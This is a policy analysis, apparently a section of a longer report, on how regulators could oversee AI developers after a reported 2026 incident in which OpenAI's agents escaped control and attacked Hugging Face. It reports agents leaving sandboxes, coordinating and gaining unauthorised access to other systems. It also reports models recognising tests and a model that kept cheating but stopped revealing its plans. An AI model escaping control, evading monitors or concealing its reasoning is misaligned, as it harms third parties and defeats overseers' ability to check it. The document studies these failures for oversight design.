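The reviewers worked without a fee, which removed one of the motives that led Gujarat's auditors to report falsely. They may still have wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because they would need its permission to investigate the next incident. They disclosed that OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, and that they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. They also stated that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

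The repeat visits made the review much better. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, and at first it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. On the third visit the reviewers received a much fuller set. They checked it by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set itself contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The reviewers could not have checked the company's data this way if they had stopped after two days.

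The reviewers' analysis had another weakness that no earlier monitor faced. They had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewers found that the summaries contained mistakes and tended to follow the attackers' account of events. They could not rule out that some of the output was deliberately misleading. They spot-checked the work but had to trust much of it. Using another developer's model as well would have been an obvious check.

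A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as America's transport accident investigators, with full control over what they publish. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, test how removing parts of that data changes the model's behaviour. With that access, reviewers could have begun to examine whether OpenAI's changes to training dealt with the cause.

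### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to properly oversee its tests of models it knew to be dangerous. It calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then.

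The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. The incidents were losses of control, not successful attacks, and some may have been minor. OpenAI was also reviewing its models' past activity, and a company that looks carefully will find more problems than one that doesn't. Regulators should avoid punishing a developer simply for listing the most incidents. But outsiders need to see the incidents to tell whether a high count reflects a careful search or poor control.

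California says OpenAI has prevented this. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and continued to "stonewall" efforts to work out appropriate fixes. OpenAI may have good reasons for caution, since details of an attack can expose weaknesses in other companies' systems, but it could share them confidentially with the state. If the allegation is true, OpenAI is asking the public to accept its repair while withholding the information the state needs to judge it.

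Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of claiming a breach of the 2025 memorandum. The memorandum preserved his right to bring other cases, but it was little help in this one. A breach of its duty to put the mission first is hard to prove, because the state would have to show what directors were thinking when they made a decision.

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, order the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted one misleading statement by each defendant to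 each of a million customers, it would be $5 billion. As in the Facebook case, nobody can predict the penalty without knowing how the court will count violations.

The court order probably matters more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. But OpenAI says it already has monitoring and is improving its sandboxes, so a general requirement might add nothing. A useful order would need tests that OpenAI could fail, such as one that measures how quickly it stops a run after an agent escapes. The state would need the incident records to set those tests well.

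OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* carried a similar statement. The complaint about fairness has some force, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI withheld information. The allegations remain unproven, and as of late November 2026 there was no reported ruling or public sign of settlement talks.

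### Other states and the FTC

OpenAI was already facing other cases. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers and use long identical passages. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. The states say it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Florida had sued earlier in the year and called its case the first by any state, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

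Because it faces so many plaintiffs, OpenAI has a reason to offer one package of changes that settles several cases together, which would spare it conflicting orders from different courts. Offering the package would also put OpenAI in a strong position to write the first draft, since no state knows OpenAI's systems as well as the company does.

Also on 14 October, the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to hand over documents about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the orders as part of a wider investigation into whether AI companies are putting consumers at risk. The investigation could lead to consent orders like Facebook's, and the FTC would then have to decide whether an assessor may rely on a developer's description of its controls or must test those controls by trying to defeat them.

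### Anthropic's own pauses

Anthropic repaired its controls in much the same way. In July 2026 it disclosed three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to Not For Private Gain, the company accidentally left its models without a sandbox, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

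Like OpenAI, Anthropic decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. These pauses put both developers at a disadvantage, because competitors could keep training. That makes the pauses more credible than a promise to do better, but it also gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to resume before it has fully tested the repair.

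## When the lessons carry over to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 repairs without an order from any regulator, but either company could soon face one. California has asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, the FTC has demanded documents from both companies, and the European Commission can make an AI developer's promises binding. The earlier cases are a good guide to such an order if these conditions hold:

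- The company knows more than the regulator.
- It gains from a remedy that is cheap or helps it sell its products.
- An outsider can measure whether the repair worked.
- There are competent monitors who do not depend on the company.
- Failing to make the repair costs the company more than it saves.
- Someone can undo the harm if the repair fails.
- The regulator stays willing to enforce the order.

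The company's knowledge and its motive create the problem, and both are clearly present in AI. The other five conditions determine whether solutions from other industries would work, and AI only partly meets them.

### Developers know more than regulators, but not always enough

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, so people inside the company knew exactly what was wrong. The OpenAI managers handling an overloaded server in July 2026 did not understand how their own agents were communicating. A developer can therefore know far more than a regulator and still misdiagnose its own failure. Under an order that relied on managers' statements, as Facebook's first privacy order did, a regulator would miss such errors. It needs the underlying transcripts and alerts so that someone else can check the diagnosis.

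Developers also have an unusual chance to profit from their remedies, because safety work can improve the product. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT from a model that only continued text.

Suppose a developer settles a case by promising to spend $400 million on monitoring its agents. It had already planned to spend $150 million of that, and more reliable agents bring in $200 million of extra sales, so the net sanction is only $50 million. The prospect of profit also affects which work the developer chooses. Customers will pay for an agent that no longer deletes their files by mistake, but not for stronger safeguards around a research model they never use, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

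### Measuring whether the repair worked

Gujarat's auditors could compare a chimney's smoke with a legal limit, but AI safety has no agreed limit of this kind. An outsider can measure some things fairly easily, such as whether an agent can leave its sandbox and how quickly staff stop it. Measuring whether a model would misuse an opportunity that nobody thought to include in the test is much harder.

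Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in a test. In the mortgage reviews, 100 clean files were good evidence that fewer than 3% of files contained errors. But a large developer may run its agents millions of times. If an agent escapes in one run out of 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without escaping. In a million real runs, it would escape about 100 times. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is practical for short automated tests.

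This calculation assumes that one run does not affect another, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time could have missed that behaviour, no matter how many tests they ran.

Models may also behave differently in tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A good test result is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use, unless the evaluator also looks at records of that use or runs tests that closely resemble it.

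*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than 40 authors, warns that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Facebook's privacy assessments came every two years. If an AI developer released a major model every three months, one such assessment would have to cover eight models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, conduct a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks in between.

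### Too few independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, using non-public information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Depending on the audit, the auditor could have access to a model's internal workings, training methods, management records and staff. Auditors would set their own measures of success and could widen the investigation if they found something new. METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom when they studied the Hugging Face attack.

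The proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider level one the best of current practice and recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels three and four are not yet feasible. Auditors therefore could not currently satisfy an order that required certainty about a developer's honesty.

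To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors, like the one that has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

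The main practical objection is that few people are qualified. An audit team needs to understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and developers compete for many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and suggest accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations. But if a rule requires many audits before enough specialists exist, general consulting firms will probably fill the gap by doing what they already know, checking whether a company follows its own procedures. PwC's reports on Facebook showed that such checks can find very little.

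OpenAI's recent choices show how small the field is. In November 2026 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four will get access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than auditing, although it will publish its findings.

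This is much deeper access than the reviewers of the July attack had. But OpenAI still chose the evaluators and the topics, and it can decide whom to invite back. If each leading developer hired several such organisations, they would keep hiring the same few. An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them, but everyone able to repeat its work may then also work for the same companies. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do some of these back-checks because they do not sell audits, although they too have usually needed the developer's permission.

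Many people who write about AI auditing have a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for Apollo, METR or Transluce, and one who works for UL Solutions, a safety-testing company. These organisations could gain work or access if developers adopted the paper's proposals. Its claims that auditing is needed therefore call for more caution than its warnings about what current audits cannot do. This stake is not a reason to dismiss the paper, since many of the people who understand these audits also carry them out.

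### An accord written by the companies it covers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems.
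- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to have drafted the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays Gold's account, adds that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before the White House meeting. Stan (2026), in *‘This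 is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, also names him as the author, citing press reports. Gold relied on an unnamed source, so it is uncertain how much of the final text Zuckerberg wrote.

Zuckerberg had already tried to influence a stricter plan, for a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he raised objections in a phone call with Trump in August. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that its appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. A company that fears a strong regulator has a reason to offer a milder arrangement first, just as a company under investigation has a reason to offer commitments.

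The four layers are sensible but ordinary. Wells Fargo had internal controls, an audit department, an outside auditor and a board risk committee while its employees were opening unauthorised accounts. The phrase "operating as intended" has the same weakness as Facebook's first assessments, because the company decides what it intends. A developer could intend to review alerts within a day, and an auditor could truthfully report that it did, even if its agents needed only an hour to attack someone.

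The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. It does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors. Her description of the gap is still accurate, but her preferred solution needs more caution, because accreditation may favour established firms like hers over research groups that know more about how models behave.

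Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, objected that the accord had no penalties or timeline. The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. There is still no penalty for missing a deadline, and four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor and decide what it may see.

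The FTC might be able to enforce part of the accord indirectly, because it can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy statements. A company that hired no auditor would risk such a case, but one that hired a friendly auditor would face much less risk, since the accord does not define "independent".

The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on common standards. Common tests would make the audits easier to compare, but competitors who set rules together risk breaking antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A regulator could adopt the tests itself, which would reduce that risk and cover companies outside the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder,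 Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

State laws have more force. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors. Crowell & Moring describe California's new legislation, signed in autumn 2026, as creating a process to validate AI auditors. Validation can keep out firms that lack the skills. But certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and validation does less for independence if developers still choose auditors from the approved list and pay them.

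### Binding commitments under the EU's AI Act

European law has a formal procedure for turning a developer's own fix into an obligation, set out in *Article 93* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The article applies to general-purpose models, but this procedure covers only those with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The Commission can first evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and can ask for access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may request measures to reduce the risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requests any of these measures, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer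 offers commitments then, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

The procedure closely resembles the one that produced Microsoft's choice screen, but it has fewer safeguards.

| | Competition law | AI Act, Article 93(3) |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before the offer | A preliminary assessment that sets out the Commission's concerns | A structured dialogue |
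| Comments from outsiders | The Commission must invite them | Article 93 does not require them |
| Reopening the case | Allowed if facts change, the company breaks its commitments or its information was misleading | Article 93 lists no grounds |
| Maximum fine | 10% of yearly turnover for breaking a commitment | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules or ignoring a requested measure |

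The lack of a comment stage matters most. Outsiders noticed the bias in Microsoft's first screen before it became binding. Article 93 does not prevent the Commission from asking security researchers or competitors to comment on a developer's offer, and it should, even if it must withhold details that would help an attacker.

The rule on fines is also less clear than in competition law. The Act provides for a fine if a developer ignores a measure that the Commission "requested", which may not cover a commitment that the developer offered. The Commission could probably argue that a developer who breaks a commitment also breaches the underlying duty to reduce systemic risk, but it would be safer to write the consequences into the decision.

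The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use commitments. Developers should find them attractive, because a developer can use them to end a case without a recall and on terms it has drafted. The Commission is in a stronger bargaining position than most American agencies, because it can order its own evaluation before it accepts an offer.

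### What failure costs, and what nobody can undo

A fine may cost a developer less than the delay needed for a proper repair. Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion and loses $500 million for each month of delay. A three-month repair would cost it $1.5 billion. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, so the developer would save money by skipping the repair even if it were certain to be fined the maximum.

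Withdrawing the model from the EU would cost the developer more than $800 million a month if a quarter of its turnover came from there. As with Wells Fargo's asset cap, the cost would continue until the company fixed the problem. A regulator could also limit the size of new training runs or the tools that agents may use. Unlike a ban on sales, these limits would cover models that the company uses only internally.

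Such a limit is a fairly credible threat because most customers could switch to a competitor's model, though it would be less credible if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on one developer. Competition also puts more pressure on an AI developer than it did on Wells Fargo. A bank loses market share if it stops growing for a year, but an AI developer that stops training for that long may fall a whole generation of models behind. A temporary hold therefore gives the developer a strong incentive to fix the problem, but also more reason to rush the repair or hide a failed test.

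Volkswagen could buy back its cars, and the mortgage servicers could at least send compensation. Some AI failures are as easy to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off or restore an earlier version. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), or someone steals them, a recall order will not bring the copies back. If the developer's AI agents steal another company's data, it cannot undo the theft either.

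Most of the earlier remedies let the company keep operating while someone checked its progress. That is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct. When they aren't, the check has to come before the release or the training run. The Boeing case is the closest comparison because nobody could undo the crashes. In that case, the FAA's control over production mattered more than the reports Boeing sent to prosecutors afterwards.

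### Whether the regulator will keep enforcing

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling such a tool under a consent order that became final that December. A year later the FTC withdrew the order, citing the Trump administration's plan to promote AI. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case as a commissioner, was the FTC's chairman by then.

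The withdrawal may have been right, because the complaint relied mostly on what customers could do with the tool and not on harm they had caused. But FTC orders normally last 20 years, and this one ended after one year. The agency could withdraw it without a judge's permission because it had issued the order itself. A company that expects such a reversal has a reason to delay an expensive repair until after the next election.

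Federal policy on testing has changed just as quickly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models that he created in June 2026. The Commerce Department also changed the name and mission of the government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025. The center's experts may be excellent, but they cannot promise that it will have the same task in three years.

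The government also wants American developers to succeed. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead. According to Crowell & Moring, its four leaders include Ferguson, whose agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An order that slowed a leading developer would work against the group's goal, though Ferguson may well keep his two roles apart.

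One protection is to have several enforcers. California and eight other states sued OpenAI within about a month, and no single official could end all of those cases. Another is to have a court issue the order. An agency can still choose not to enforce a consent decree, but it needs a judge's approval to change the decree.

### The case for letting developers lead

A regulator that wrote the technical details of a fix for an AI system could make the system less safe. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but largely stopped revealing it. A regulator might easily have ordered that penalty because it sounds like a direct way to stop cheating, but it would have removed the evidence that OpenAI's monitors now depend on.

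Speed is another advantage. A developer can change its safeguards the day it discovers a weakness, while an agency may need months to approve a plan that is out of date by the time it takes effect. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work before anyone could have forced them to. Developers also disclose more when they expect to keep control of the remedy. If every disclosure led to an order drafted by a hostile agency, they would look less carefully for incidents.

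These arguments support letting the developer choose its methods, but not letting it decide whether they worked or when it can resume risky work. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise to do everything themselves, but they also want those auditors to set their own tests.

### An order for an AI developer

Suppose a developer's agents have escaped from a training environment and broken into another company's computers. The FTC and several states sue, and the developer offers to settle. The order lets the developer design the fix and specifies how others will evaluate it.

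| Clause | Condition it addresses |
|---|---|
| The developer hands over all transcripts, alerts and internal reports on the incident. The agencies can reopen the case if it left out anything important. | The developer knows more than the regulator. |
| The developer pays a separate cash penalty and gets no credit for money spent on the repair. It must repair its internal research systems as well as its products. | It gains from a cheap or marketable remedy. |
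| An outside team runs 100 unannounced escape drills. The developer must block the agent or stop the run within 30 minutes every time. | An outsider can measure success. |
| A pass covers only the models, tools and safeguards in the drills. A major change to any of them, or a serious incident, requires new drills. | Results must stay valid as the models change. |
| The agencies pick the monitor at random from qualified applicants and pay it from money the developer deposits. A second organisation repeats a fifth of the drills. | Monitors do not depend on the developer. |
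| Until it passes, the developer may not start larger training runs or give its most capable agents access to outside networks. | Failure costs more than it saves. |
| It may not release a new model or publish any model's weights before passing. | Some harm cannot be undone. |
| A court enters the order as a consent decree, with the states as parties. It ends after the developer passes in two consecutive years. | The regulator stays willing to enforce. |

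In each drill, the monitor instructs an agent to escape from a sealed copy of the training environment and doesn't tell the staff on duty. Some drills use hundreds of agents at once, because the July attack depended on coordination. The monitor also reviews records of normal work, since an agent told to escape may behave differently from one that escapes on its own.

The number of drills is a compromise. A developer whose safeguards fail 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100, compared with about 90% if they fail 0.1% of the time. But if the developer could try again every month, it would have nearly a 40% chance of passing within ten months with safeguards that still failed 3% of the time. The order therefore has to require the developer to explain and fix the cause of each failure before the next attempt, and the monitor to change the drills. A pass would still provide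 little evidence about escapes that happen once in 10,000 runs, so the monitor should add large automated tests for the types of failure that a computer can score.

If fewer than three teams qualify as monitor, choosing one at random achieves little. The agencies would do better to combine specialists from several organisations and ask a government tester to repeat their work. Free use of the developer's models would count as payment. Team members could not work for the developer for three years afterwards.

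Suppose the developer fails four drills in March, repairs the cause and passes in June. At $500 million a month, the three-month hold costs it $1.5 billion, and a faster repair would have saved it money. If it upgrades its agents in August, it must pass again before giving the new version access to outside networks.

No developer would accept these terms just because a regulator asked for them. The agencies would need a case they were willing to take to trial, and the power to keep asking for the records if the developer refused. The White House accord gives them neither, but California's lawsuit could provide both if the state can prove what it alleges.
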